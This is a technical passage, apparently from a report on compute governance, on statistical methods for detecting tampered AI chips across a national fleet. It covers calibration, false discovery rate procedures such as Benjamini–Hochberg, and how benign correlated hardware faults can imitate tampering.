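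Tampering with 20% of a national fleet seems unlikely, but one operator could tamper with 20% of its own chips. If the verifier estimated a separate null for each operator, tampering on that scale would skew the operator's null enough to hide nearly all of the tampering. Estimating the null from other operators' chips of the same type is safer, much as TrainSDC leaves each GPU out of the median used to judge it.

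This problem is avoidable for some signals because tampering can push them in only one direction. A diverted chip will usually reply later than it should, so the verifier could estimate the width of the curve from the quick replies alone. This works if the curve is symmetric, which is doubtful for pings because congestion only adds delay.

The empirical null also requires extrapolation, because it is fitted to the middle of the distribution but applied almost five standard deviations away. In *Comment*, a published reply to Efron, Rice and Spiegelhalter (2008) found the rationale for his steps "unattractively ad hoc", although their own more formal model gave similar results.

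### Separate calibration and drift

Untampered chips differ by model, firmware version, age and cooling. A single calibration set gives the right false alarm rate on average, but the rate can be far off for individual groups. Suppose 10% of the fleet is air-cooled and, because its readings vary more, produces every false alarm. A fleet-wide α of 10⁻⁶ then means a rate of 10⁻⁵ for air-cooled chips and zero for the rest. Operators with air cooling would face ten times their share of investigations. The threshold would also be higher than necessary for all other chips, so the test would miss more tampering among them.

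The obvious remedy is a separate calibration set for each group, but this leaves fewer records in each set. Four chip models, five firmware versions, four age bands and two kinds of cooling make 160 groups. If the groups are equally large, one day's 10 million records leave 62,500 for each, and the smallest possible p-value rises to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Getting it back to 10⁻⁶ takes 16 days of records from the whole fleet, or longer if a chip's records are similar from day to day.

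A limit on false alarms can still hold after splitting the fleet into groups. *Simultaneous inference* (2008), which examines when to combine testing problems, notes that if a Bayesian version of the false discovery rate stays below q in each group, it also stays below q for the groups combined.

A less demanding compromise is to standardize the scores within each group, by subtracting the group's median and dividing by its spread, and then pool them to estimate the tail. In TrainSDC, the highest threshold for raw deviations on Llama was 48 times the lowest, depending on where in the network the detector measured. For standardized scores it was 2.5 times the lowest, so standardizing removed most of the difference, but the tails still did not match.

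The verifier should define groups by facts it can check. Attestation can confirm a firmware version, but the verifier may have to take the operator's word for the type of cooling. An operator hiding tampering would gain by claiming its chips belong to the group with the noisiest records.

Calibration also goes out of date. If a firmware update raises every score by half a standard deviation, too little to notice on any one chip, a bell-curve threshold set for 10 false alarms a day will produce about 105. After an update, the verifier must build a new calibration set, and it cannot get very small p-values until that set has enough records. If 100,000 chips receive the update first, the smallest possible p-value after one day is 10⁻⁵. Ten days of records would lower it to 10⁻⁶ on paper, but those records would come from the same 100,000 chips rather than a million different ones.

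To handle drift, TrainSDC updates its thresholds using a sliding window of the latest 64 accepted steps. It leaves the largest deviation out of each update, and it never lets a threshold fall below its originally calibrated level, so an unusually quiet period cannot make it oversensitive. Such a window would suit chips whose readings change slowly with age. But a patient tamperer could change a chip's readings a little at a time, and the thresholds would adjust to the changes.

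### Tampered chips in the calibration set

Few verifiers could be certain that every chip in the calibration set is clean. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied the effect of contaminated calibration data. Their bound implies that contamination can raise the false alarm rate only slightly above the target α, to at most α(1 + n₁/n₀), where n₁ is the number of contaminated records and n₀ the number of clean ones. If 10% of the records were contaminated, the rate would be at most about 1.11α.

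Tampered chips in the calibration set usually lower the false alarm rate, because they occupy the top ranks and make every new chip look less extreme. As a result, the test misses more tampered chips. In experiments on six image datasets with a target α of 1%, the actual false alarm rate fell to 0.8% when 1% of the calibration records were contaminated and to 0.4% when 5% were. With a clean calibration set, the test would have detected 17% more outliers in the first case and 96% more in the second.

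Fleet-scale thresholds are much more sensitive to contamination. Suppose the verifier calibrates on 10 million records and unknowingly includes 100 tampered chips, or 1 in 100,000. At an α of 10⁻⁶, a new chip raises an alarm only if at most 9 records score at least as high. A new chip tampered with in the same way as those 100 has only about a 10% chance of ranking that high among them, so the test would miss most such chips.

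Deleting the highest-scoring records without checking them removes untampered chips that happen to score high, along with the tampered ones. In the image experiments, this raised the false alarm rate from the intended 1% to 1.7% at the lowest contamination and 3.6% at the highest. Bashari and colleagues recommend examining the highest-scoring records by hand and removing only the confirmed outliers. With 50 examinations, this kept the false alarm rate at or just below 1% and recovered most of the lost detections. Using only a small clean set of 50 records failed completely, because a set that size cannot give a p-value as low as 1%.

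For chips, this means inspecting the highest-scoring machines in the calibration set before relying on it. The method's proof covers at most α(n + 1) examinations, which is 10 in the fleet example and too few to find 100 tampered chips. In one experiment the method kept working beyond that limit, but the paper attributes this to the outliers not being adversarial, which a verifier cannot count on.

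### Reading a histogram of p-values

A histogram of the p-values from one round of tests can reveal many kinds of calibration error. If the calibration is right and nobody has tampered with any chips, all p-values are equally likely and the histogram is flat. With 10 million chips and 20 bars, each bar should contain 500,000 chips, give or take roughly 1,000 if the calibration set is also 10 million independent records.

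| Shape | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Flat, with a tall bar next to 0 | Tampered chips, or an innocent fault missing from the calibration set |
| Sloping down from 0 to 1 | Scores have risen since calibration, for example after an update |
| Sloping up from 0 to 1 | Scores have fallen since calibration |
| High at both ends | Scores vary more than they did in the calibration set |
| High in the middle | Scores vary less than they did in the calibration set |
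| Almost nothing next to 0, otherwise flat | Tampered chips in the calibration set |

The verifier should draw a separate p-value histogram for each group of chips, because a downward slope in one group and an upward slope in another can add up to a flat total. Pass-or-fail signals need a different check, since nearly all their p-values equal 1. A flat histogram is also no evidence of a clean fleet if the calibration records came from the same chips, because tampered chips then make up the same share of the calibration and test data, and the histogram is flat however many there are.

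The right-hand side gives a rough estimate of how many chips are not behaving normally. Bates and colleagues use a formula by the statistician John Storey, which assumes that p-values above some level λ come almost entirely from null cases:

estimated share of untampered chips = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ)).

If 4,990,000 of 10 million p-values are above 0.5, the estimated share of untampered chips is 99.8%, which leaves about 20,000 chips to explain. Chance can move this count by about 3,000 in either direction, so the estimate could reveal mass diversion but not 100 tampered chips.

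An ordinary histogram also hides the region that matters most, since only about 10 untampered chips in 10 million should have a p-value below 10⁻⁶. The verifier should therefore count the p-values below 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ and compare the counts with the expected 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10. Bridges and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on simulated network traffic, with about 2,500 detectors producing 1.57 million scores in five and a half hours. They set a threshold meant to allow at most one alert a minute and got 0.64 a minute. They recommend refitting the model when the count stays above the expected number. A verifier should be careful with this advice, because real tampering also raises the count, and refitting every time would make the test treat tampering as normal. Before refitting, the verifier should inspect some of the chips with low p-values and check whether the excess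 began with an update.

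## Choosing which error rate to control, and running the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

With calibrated p-values, the verifier can rank 10 million chips from most to least suspicious, but it still has to choose a cut-off. The right cut-off depends on what will happen to the chips above it. A false public accusation can do lasting harm, while a false lead wastes an inspector's visit. Statisticians use different error rates for these situations, and on a large fleet the resulting cut-offs can differ by a factor of 10,000.

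### The family-wise error rate and public accusations

The **family-wise error rate** is the probability of at least one false alarm across a set of tests. A verifier that publicly names every operator with a flagged chip would want to keep this rate low, because one mistake could discredit the program.

The simplest way to control it is the Bonferroni method. For a family-wise error rate of 10%, the verifier flags a chip only if

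p ≤ 0.1 / m,

where m is the number of tests. For 10 million chips the cut-off is 10⁻⁸. The probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10 million × 10⁻⁸, or 10%. The argument works whether or not the chips behave independently. Ten percent is lenient for a public accusation, but using the same figure for each error rate makes them easier to compare.

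A stricter cut-off misses more tampering. In the bell-curve example, where tampering shifts a chip's reading by five standard deviations, a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ catches only 27% of tampered chips. Lowering the family-wise error rate to 5% reduces this to 23%.

Holm's method can flag more chips than Bonferroni with the same limit on errors. The verifier compares the smallest p-value with 0.1/m, the next with 0.1/(m − 1), the next with 0.1/(m − 2), and so on, flagging chips until a p-value exceeds its cut-off. The textbook *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose N chips are untampered. With probability at least 90%, none of them has a p-value of 0.1/N or less. In that case, as long as the verifier has flagged only tampered chips, at least N chips remain, so the cut-off is at most 0.1/N and the verifier cannot flag an untampered chip next.

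Holm's method gains practically nothing on a national fleet. After flagging 100 chips, the verifier would compare the next p-value with 0.1/9,999,900, which is 1.00001 × 10⁻⁸.

A family-wise error rate of 10% does not mean that an accusation has a 90% chance of being right. Hemerik points out that if every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is false, however strict the cut-off. A verifier should therefore collect more evidence before accusing anyone. This also makes the statistics easier, because if inspectors gather fresh, independent evidence on 100 flagged chips, only 100 hypotheses are left to test, and the Bonferroni cut-off rises from 10⁻⁸ to 0.001.

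### The expected number of false alarms and a fixed staff

An inspectorate with a fixed staff mostly needs to know how many wasted visits to plan for. It can set a limit on the **expected number of false alarms** in each round of tests. If the limit is γ, the verifier flags every chip with

p ≤ γ / m.

For 10 false alarms a day, the cut-off is 10⁻⁶. The budget of 1,000 false alarms a year is the same rule with γ = 2.7 a day, which gives α = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷.

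This is the Bonferroni rule with a larger numerator. Gordon, Glazko and colleagues (2007) argue in *Control of the mean number of false discoveries, Bonferroni and stability* that the method has a reputation for excessive caution because people usually choose tiny values for γ. They give the example of a γ of 0.6 with 40,000 hypotheses. This is nearly useless for family-wise control, since it guarantees only a 40% chance of no false alarms, but an average of 0.6 false alarms in 40,000 tests is still quite strict.

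Limiting an average may not be enough for a team that would be overwhelmed on a bad day. Such a team can instead limit the probability of k or more false alarms, which Hemerik calls the k-family-wise error rate. To keep this probability below 5%, the team can flag chips with p ≤ k × 0.05/m, which gives a cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for k = 10. This rule holds under any dependence between chips, which makes it very cautious. If the chips were independent, a cut-off of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ would be low enough, and the detection probability would be 55% instead of 37%.

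A fixed limit on false alarms doesn't account for how much tampering there is. Ten wasted visits a day are a lot if inspectors find no tampered chips, but few if they find 1,000.

### The false discovery rate and lists of leads

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed an error rate that takes the real discoveries into account. They argued that a false discovery does less damage the more discoveries there are. One of their examples is screening chemicals for new drugs. Researchers want as many candidates as possible, but too many false leads would burden the next phase of testing. A verifier who sends inspectors to follow up leads faces much the same tradeoff.

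If a round of tests produces R alarms, of which V are false, then the **false discovery proportion** is

V / R,

or zero if there are no alarms. The **false discovery rate** (FDR) is the average of this proportion over many repetitions of the round. With an FDR limit of q = 0.1, the verifier accepts about one false lead for every nine real ones when the list is long.

Benjamini and Hochberg explain why the limit has to apply to an average. If nobody has tampered with any chip, the false discovery proportion is 1 whenever there is an alarm and 0 otherwise, and no method that ever raises an alarm can prevent this. The average of the proportion, the FDR, then equals the family-wise error rate. If some chips have been tampered with, the FDR is no higher than the family-wise error rate and often much lower, so limiting the FDR instead allows a higher cut-off.

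### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) has three steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and call them p(1), p(2), …, p(m).
2. Find the largest k for which p(k) ≤ qk/m.
3. Flag the k chips with the smallest p-values. If no k meets the condition, flag nothing.

For 10 million chips and q = 0.1, the limit qk/m rises by 10⁻⁸ with each rank. Suppose the smallest p-values on one day are as follows, and all later ones are above their limits:

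| Rank k | p-value | Limit qk/m | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| 2 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | No |
| 3 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| 4 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | No |
| 5 | 14 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | No |

The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 3, so the verifier flags the first three chips. This includes the second chip, even though its p-value exceeds its own limit. Bonferroni and Holm would each flag only the first chip.

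Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure (BH) to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The doctors had made 15 comparisons, and the four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095. With a family-wise error rate of 5%, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0033 and three comparisons pass. Under BH with q = 5%, the fourth, which compared deaths in hospital, also passes because 0.0095 is below 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.0133. In a larger example with 279 tests on property sales, Hemerik made 36 discoveries with Holm's method and 58 with BH.

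BH finds the longest list of flagged chips for which the estimated false share is no higher than q. If the verifier flags every chip with a p-value of at most t, it should expect no more than m × t false alarms. Dividing m × t by the number of chips flagged gives the estimated false share. At t = 10⁻⁶ the verifier expects up to 10 false alarms. If it has flagged 100 chips, the estimate is 10%, which is acceptable, but if it has flagged only 40, the estimate is 25% and the verifier has to lower the cut-off.

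### Why the procedure controls the FDR

The estimate alone doesn't prove that the FDR stays below q, because the verifier chooses the cut-off after seeing the data. Benjamini and Hochberg proved by induction that it does if the p-values of untampered chips are independent of one another and of the p-values of tampered chips. One can prove this more briefly by considering one untampered chip at a time.

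Let K be the number of chips the verifier would flag if one untampered chip's p-value were replaced with 0. K depends only on the other chips' p-values, so it is independent of this chip's real p-value.

If the real p-value is at most qK/m, restoring it changes nothing, so the verifier flags this chip and K chips in total. If the real p-value is higher, the chip stays off the list. The chance that an untampered chip has a p-value of at most qK/m is itself qK/m. When the chip is on the list, it adds 1/K to the false discovery proportion. Its average contribution is therefore

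(qK/m) × (1/K) = q/m.

The K cancels out, so a longer list does not increase the contribution. With m₀ untampered chips, the contributions add up to

FDR = q × m₀/m ≤ q.

The equality holds when an untampered chip's p-value is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. With coarser p-values, the FDR may be lower. Hemerik notes that the upper limit also holds under certain kinds of positive dependence between chips.

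The proof makes no assumptions about the p-values of tampered chips. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) also states the guarantee without any. A tamperer therefore cannot push the FDR above q by changing its tampered chips' readings, provided that it cannot influence the readings of untampered chips.

### Ten million chips

The BH cut-off rises with the number of chips flagged. If the verifier flags 100 chips, the cut-off is 0.1 × 100/10 million, or 10⁻⁶. If it flags only one, the cut-off is 10⁻⁸, the same as under Bonferroni, so BH makes a lone tampered chip no easier to detect.

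The next table compares the three error rates, again assuming independent chips and a shift of five standard deviations. Each cell gives the average number of tampered chips found in one round, followed by the average number of false alarms.

| Tampered chips | Family-wise error rate of 10% | Ten expected false alarms | FDR of 10% (BH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 0.12 |
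| 1 | 0.27 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 10 | 0.28 and 0.15 |
| 100 | 27 and 0.1 | 60 and 10 | 56 and 6 |
| 1,000 | 270 and 0.1 | 600 and 10 | 760 and 84 |
| 10,000 | 2,700 and 0.1 | 6,000 and 10 | 9,000 and 1,000 |

With 100 tampered chips, BH finds twice as many as Bonferroni and raises about six false alarms. With 10,000, it finds more than three times as many. BH does much better than Bonferroni in this fleet even when only 1 chip in 100,000 is tampered with, although Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, warn that controlling the FDR gains little over Bonferroni when real effects are very rare, as they usually are in genetics. The gain depends on the number of detectable tampered chips, and even a tiny share of a very large fleet can be a substantial number.

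If only one chip has been tampered with, the fixed limit of ten false alarms is the better choice because it finds that chip about twice as often. A verifier that mainly fears one small, well-hidden operation may therefore prefer the fixed limit, despite the steady number of wasted visits.

The workload is also more predictable under a fixed cut-off. Gordon and colleagues compared the two approaches in 500 simulated genetic experiments, each with 1,255 genes, of which 125 really differed between two samples. They tuned both methods so that about 4% of discoveries were false on average. With independent genes, the methods gave equally long lists of discoveries in 425 of the 500 experiments, but the length varied somewhat more with BH. When the genes were correlated, BH sometimes produced much longer lists.

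If nobody has tampered with any chip, every flag is false. BH with q = 0.1 then flags at least one chip in one round out of ten, or about 36 times a year with daily rounds. If the chips are independent, it flags only one chip in about four out of five of those rounds.

Rare tampering also makes the 10% figure misleading, because the FDR is an average over all rounds and a round without alarms counts as 0% false. With one tampered chip in the fleet, BH flags something in about 35% of rounds, so the average false share in those rounds is 10%/35%, or about 29%. According to *Bon-EV*, a paper on a related procedure, Storey proposed a "positive false discovery rate" that covers only cases with at least one discovery. This rate is closer to what the inspector wants to know, but no procedure can keep it low in a clean fleet, where it is always 100% because every alarm is false.

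Even with a long list, the false share varies from round to round. In the example with 100 tampered chips, it is usually between about 3% and 18%. Limiting the average false share also puts a weak limit on how often bad rounds occur, even without assuming independence. If the FDR is at most 10%, no more than 20% of rounds can have at least half of their alarms false.

Hemerik describes methods that give a confidence statement about a particular list of results. In a study of riboflavin production with 4,088 p-values, one such method showed with 95% confidence that at least 90 of the 100 most extreme results were real. A treaty body might find this kind of statement more useful than an average over hypothetical repetitions.

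BH can also flag a small number of chips only if their p-values can be small enough. A calibration set of a million records gives no conformal p-value below 10⁻⁶, so with q = 0.1 the verifier can flag either at least 100 chips or none. The minimum is higher for pass-or-fail signals. In the attestation example, where each failure has a p-value of 0.0005, BH flags the failures only if at least 50,000 chips fail on the same day. To find a small number of altered chips, the verifier would have to combine attestation with another signal.

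Extensive tampering raises the cut-off for everyone, which can be unfair to honest operators. Suppose someone tampers with 1,000 chips at one site so crudely that their p-values are practically zero. BH would flag about 1,111 chips, with a cut-off of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and about 111 of the flags would be false. If all 100 sites have the same number of chips, about 110 of these false alarms would occur at other sites. The FDR is still 10%, but the other operators face far more false alarms than they would without the tampering. A tamperer might deliberately let some chips be caught to keep inspectors busy elsewhere.

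### Storey's adjustment

The proof gives an FDR of q × m₀/m, which is lower than q if some chips are tampered with. If half of all chips were tampered with, BH with q = 0.1 would have an FDR of only 5% and miss tampering unnecessarily. Storey (2002) took a different approach, which uses an estimate of the share of untampered chips. The verifier estimates this share from the number of large p-values, then runs BH with q divided by the estimate. If the estimate is 50%, the cut-off for a list of any given length doubles.

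The adjustment gains almost nothing on a nearly clean fleet. Dividing by the 99.8% from the histogram example raises q only from 0.1 to 0.1002. With 100 tampered chips, the correct adjustment would be one part in 100,000, far smaller than the random error in the estimate. The method is more useful within a small group of chips where tampering may be widespread.

*Adaptive Storey's null proportion estimator* (Gao, 2023) found that the method's power depends heavily on the level above which p-values count as large. Fixing this level in advance can lose detections, while existing ways of choosing it from the data can break the FDR guarantee. Gao proposed a way of choosing it that keeps the guarantee, with significant gains when a considerable share of the cases are real but weak effects. A national fleet with a few hundred tampered chips would have a far smaller share of real effects.

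The adjustment can also make a calibration error worse. If a firmware update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the share of p-values above 0.5 falls from 50% to 31%. Storey's formula then estimates that 62% of chips are untampered and raises q by more than half, when the p-values are already too small. For a national fleet, the verifier should probably leave the adjustment out.

### How suspicious is one flagged chip?

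An FDR of 10% is an average over the whole list, so an operator with a chip on the list usually can't conclude that the chip is 90% likely to have been tampered with. The chips at the top are much more suspicious than those near the cut-off.

The **local false discovery rate** is the probability that one particular flagged chip is a false alarm, given its p-value. For a chip with a p-value of p, it is approximately

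(untampered chips with p-values near p) / (all chips with p-values near p).

The following values are for the fleet with 100 tampered chips, where BH typically sets its cut-off at about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

| Reading, in standard deviations above normal | p-value | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.2% |
| 5.5 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 3% |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 27% |
| 4.85 (the BH cut-off) | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 44% |

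The list as a whole has an FDR of 10%, but the last chip on it is almost as likely to be untampered as tampered with. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (*The edge of discovery*, 2022) found the same pattern when they repeated some of Benjamini and Hochberg's original simulations. In some settings with q = 5%, the last discovery was false more than 30% of the time. In a simulation of 64 tests with q = 20%, it was false more than half the time.

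They recommend judging each discovery by its own costs and benefits. If a false alarm costs c times as much as a real discovery is worth, the verifier should flag a chip only if its local false discovery rate is at most

1 / (1 + c).

If a wasted check does a quarter as much harm as a real discovery does good, then c is 0.25 and the verifier can accept an 80% chance of a false alarm. If a wrongful accusation does 99 times as much harm as a real discovery does good, the limit is 1%. In the fleet with 100 tampered chips, these limits correspond to p-value cut-offs of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁹. The verifier can therefore use one ranking to decide on different responses, repeating the ping for many chips and making accusations only about the few at the top.

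The verifier rarely knows enough to calculate the local rate exactly, but a procedure by Soloff and colleagues controls it for the last chip flagged. The verifier chooses a limit ℓ, finds the k from 0 to m that minimizes p(k) − ℓk/m, with the value at k = 0 set to zero, and flags the k chips with the smallest p-values. The probability that the last chip flagged is a false alarm is then ℓ times the share of untampered chips, again counting a round that flags no chips as a success. Applied to the five small p-values in the earlier table, the procedure flags one chip with ℓ = 0.1 and three with ℓ = 0.2. The guarantee assumes independent tests, and it extends to the other flagged chips only if a smaller p-value is always stronger evidence of tampering.

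The usual definition of the local false discovery rate treats whether each chip has been tampered with as random, with some prior probability. Operators might object to a verifier that assumes in advance how many of them are guilty. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) defines a version that requires no prior probability.

Even so, the result depends on the rest of the fleet. A chip with a p-value of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ has a 27% chance of being a false alarm if 100 chips are tampered with, but a 79% chance if only 10 are. A verifier that has to justify action against one operator will need evidence about that operator's chips, such as inspection results.

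### Weights for riskier chips

So far we have applied the same cut-off to every chip, but a verifier may have good reason to suspect some more than others, for example because a reseller with a record of violations has handled them. In a method described by Roeder and Wasserman, the verifier uses this information to give each chip a weight w, with an average of 1 over the whole fleet, and replaces each p-value p with p/w. Bonferroni and BH both keep their guarantees when applied to these weighted p-values.

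Suppose the verifier gives a weight of 20 to the riskiest 1% of chips. The other chips must then have a weight of about 0.81 to keep the average at 1. Under Bonferroni with a family-wise error rate of 10%, the risky chips get a cut-off of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the others 8.1 × 10⁻⁹. The detection probability for risky chips rises from 27% to 47%, while for the others it falls only to 26%. The weights increase the total number of detections if more than about 6% of tampered chips are in the risky group.

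Roeder and Wasserman show more generally that a few large weights can help a lot when they are right and do little harm when they are wrong, as long as the smallest weight stays close to 1. They also warn that weights based on outside information are prone to bias.

The statistical guarantee does not prevent unfair weights, because it holds for any non-negative weights with the right average. A verifier could put all the weight on one country's chips, exempting all others, and still keep its family-wise error rate below 10%. Even in the milder example, the risky 1% of chips would account for 20% of all false alarms. An untampered chip in this group would be about 25 times as likely to raise a false alarm as one outside it, so an operator who is in the group only because of its location could reasonably object.

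Biased weights can also lead to findings that seem to support them. If tampering is equally common in every group but the verifier flags and inspects more chips in one group, it will find more violations there. Using those findings to set the next weights would keep the extra scrutiny on that group. Inspecting some chips at random would let the verifier compare the groups more fairly.

Tamperers can exploit weights by working where the weights are low. A chip with a weight of zero can't be detected, whatever its p-value. Keeping the weights secret makes this harder, but it also prevents operators from challenging them. A minimum weight close to 1 is probably a better defence. In the example, a tamperer who learned the weights and avoided the risky group would have a 26% chance of being detected, compared with 27% in a fleet without weights.

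The verifier must also set the weights without looking at the p-values they will apply to. Otherwise it could raise the weight of any chip that had narrowly missed the cut-off, and the limit on false alarms would no longer hold. If the verifier recorded the weights before each round, perhaps with an independent auditor, operators could check that it had not changed them afterwards.

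## How benign faults in one cluster imitate tampering

The proof that BH keeps the FDR below q assumes that untampered chips behave independently. This is often untrue of real chips because their ordinary faults bunch together. One chip may fail repeatedly, neighboring chips may fail together, or a whole site may change at once. Any of these can look like tampering. A chip that raises an alarm every week looks like a tampered chip, and a site where every reading moves overnight looks like one whose operator has altered everything. The best available evidence comes from studies of hardware faults in ordinary computing clusters.

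### One chip that keeps raising alarms

An extreme case comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers its 1,168 GPUs over 855 days. The paper's main error counts include only the 848 NVIDIA Ampere GPUs, because the newer H100s were not yet in regular operation.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Count | Share |
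|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontained memory error | The GPU fails to confine a memory fault to the program it affects | 38,905 | 61.5% |
| Memory management error | A program, driver or hardware fault leads to an invalid memory access | 18,876 | 29.8% |
| NVLink error | A direct connection between GPUs in one server fails | 2,987 | 4.7% |
| Control processor error | The small processor that manages the GPU stops answering | 2,136 | 3.4% |
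| Six other types | Various faults, including GPUs that the host can no longer reach | 349 | 0.6% |

One GPU produced about 38,500 uncontained memory errors, which was 99% of that type and 61% of all errors in the table. Anyone who divided all the errors by the number of GPUs would conclude that a typical GPU had one every 11 or 12 days. Without that GPU, the interval is 29 days.

The errors also came in bursts. In May 2022 one memory error persisted for 17 days and produced over a million duplicate log lines. Cui and colleagues merged identical messages from the same GPU that arrived within five seconds of each other, and the table shows the counts after merging. Most of the uncontained memory errors date from Delta's testing phase, so a verifier should probably expect the most errors at newly built sites.

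Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports a similar concentration in a newer cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in 63 servers. Lablup, which makes software for running such clusters, counted 17 failures in 55 days, or about 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ per chip per day. That is not far from the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run. Over 73 days and 224 training sessions, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions (cases where a session ran without a particular server).

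However, a server could be excluded without having failed. The large sessions used 60 servers, so three were left out even when all 63 worked. Operators also kept servers they distrusted out of the large sessions by giving them small jobs. For the three most excluded servers, these jobs overlapped with 100%, 97% and 69% of the excluded time. Two of the three had repeatedly slowed down training, a fault that may not produce an error code. The exclusion record therefore mixes confirmed faults with the operators' judgment, and a verifier who used it as a list of faulty machines would repeat the operators' mistakes.

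Some evidence suggests that this kind of judgment can be poor. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analyzed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with about 24,000 GPUs. Many researchers there excluded servers from their own jobs, but these exclusions did not correlate strongly with actual failures.

Kokolis and colleagues built a detector for what they call lemon nodes, which are servers that repeatedly make jobs fail but pass routine health checks. It found 40, which made up 1.2% of the larger cluster and 1.7% of the smaller one. More than 85% of these suspected lemons later failed a test. The share of large jobs that failed dropped from 14% to 4%. The GPU was the root cause in only 28% of cases, while memory modules accounted for 21% and the startup software for 8%. Repeated alarms about the same chip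 may therefore be caused by a fault elsewhere in the server.

A chip can also be defective from the factory. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 per million chips in Google's data centers sometimes compute wrong results without any error message. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 hardware platforms. The median defective AI accelerator gave wrong outputs repeatedly, at a rate of 916,000 per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days.

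At these rates the example fleet would have 10,000 such chips. If a tamper test checked their calculations around the clock, and every one of them matched the median, they would cause about 220 false alarms a day. Averaged over the fleet, α would be only 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. But each defective chip would raise about eight alarms a year, which a chip with the average α would almost never do. Those alarms are strong evidence that the chip differs from its neighbors, but they don't show that anyone tampered with it.

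The wrong results may not look accidental either. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in a data center GPU. About half of the corrupted values were zeros, and most of the rest were ordinary-looking numbers. The errors tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth position, because GPUs process data in parallel groups. An investigator who expects accidental errors to be random could easily mistake this pattern for sabotage.

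Finally, one fault can set off several checks on the same chip. In Meta's larger cluster, 43% of errors on the PCIe bus, which connects a GPU to its host computer, came with a report that the GPU had become unreachable, and 21% came with a third kind of alert as well. A verifier could mistakenly treat a missing reply and a failed identity check as independent evidence when one fault caused both. If each has a p-value of 0.001, multiplying them gives one in a million, although the second may add almost nothing to the first.

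### Neighboring chips that fail together

Chips in one server share connections, power and a host computer. Most NVLink errors on Delta stayed on one GPU, but 14% or 16% involved two or more in the same server (Cui and colleagues give both figures). On 35 occasions, an error hit all eight GPUs in a server. Delta had only 48 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, so all 35 cases came from six servers.

Repairs can also take working chips offline. When one GPU on Delta needs a reset, the staff usually restart the whole server to keep its software consistent. They first let running jobs finish, and the process can take up to 48 hours. A verifier who pings each chip daily may then see four or eight GPUs disappear because of a fault in one. Kokolis and colleagues expect NVIDIA's GB200 systems to change the unit of repair from a server to a rack, which in the example fleet means 72 chips.

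Heat links chips across servers. The best long-term records come from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. According to *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment* (2025), each cabinet held three stacked cages, and the GPUs in a cage, up to 32 of them, shared cooling and power. *SSH-Net* (2026), which analyzes 19,319 GPUs from Titan, finds that GPUs in the top cages survived less well than those in the bottom cages. Position in the cabinet therefore predicts failure, and a tamper sensor that reacts to temperature could well be biased by position too.

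Physical distance is only one measure of how close two chips are. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) also measures how many network connections separate two of Titan's GPUs. Chips can also affect each other through the software that assigns work. At Meta, one job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times. The restarts pushed lower-priority jobs off their machines, causing 548 interruptions that involved over 7,000 GPUs, most of which presumably had nothing wrong with them.

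### A whole site that changes at once

A **common-cause fault** is one benign event that affects many chips together. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, about one every 107 days. The network caused three, the file system two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply one. None began with a GPU, so even perfect chips would not have prevented them.

One such event can produce all four kinds of tamper signal. Suppose a power surge damages several hundred servers. Their chips stop replying to pings. Technicians break the seals to open the enclosures and replace some of the GPUs, so the serial numbers no longer match the inventory. The new GPUs may arrive with different firmware and fail attestation. Lablup describes a smaller problem similar to this last one, in which nobody renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement and the repaired servers could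 not rejoin the cluster for hours.

Software can change a site's recorded failure rate without damaging any hardware. The 30-day average failure rate in Meta's larger research cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. In late 2023 the main cause of failures was a driver bug. In spring 2024 a new health check began catching a storage problem that had probably existed before. A verifier who introduces a new tamper test should likewise expect alarms to rise on the first day, even though no chip has changed.

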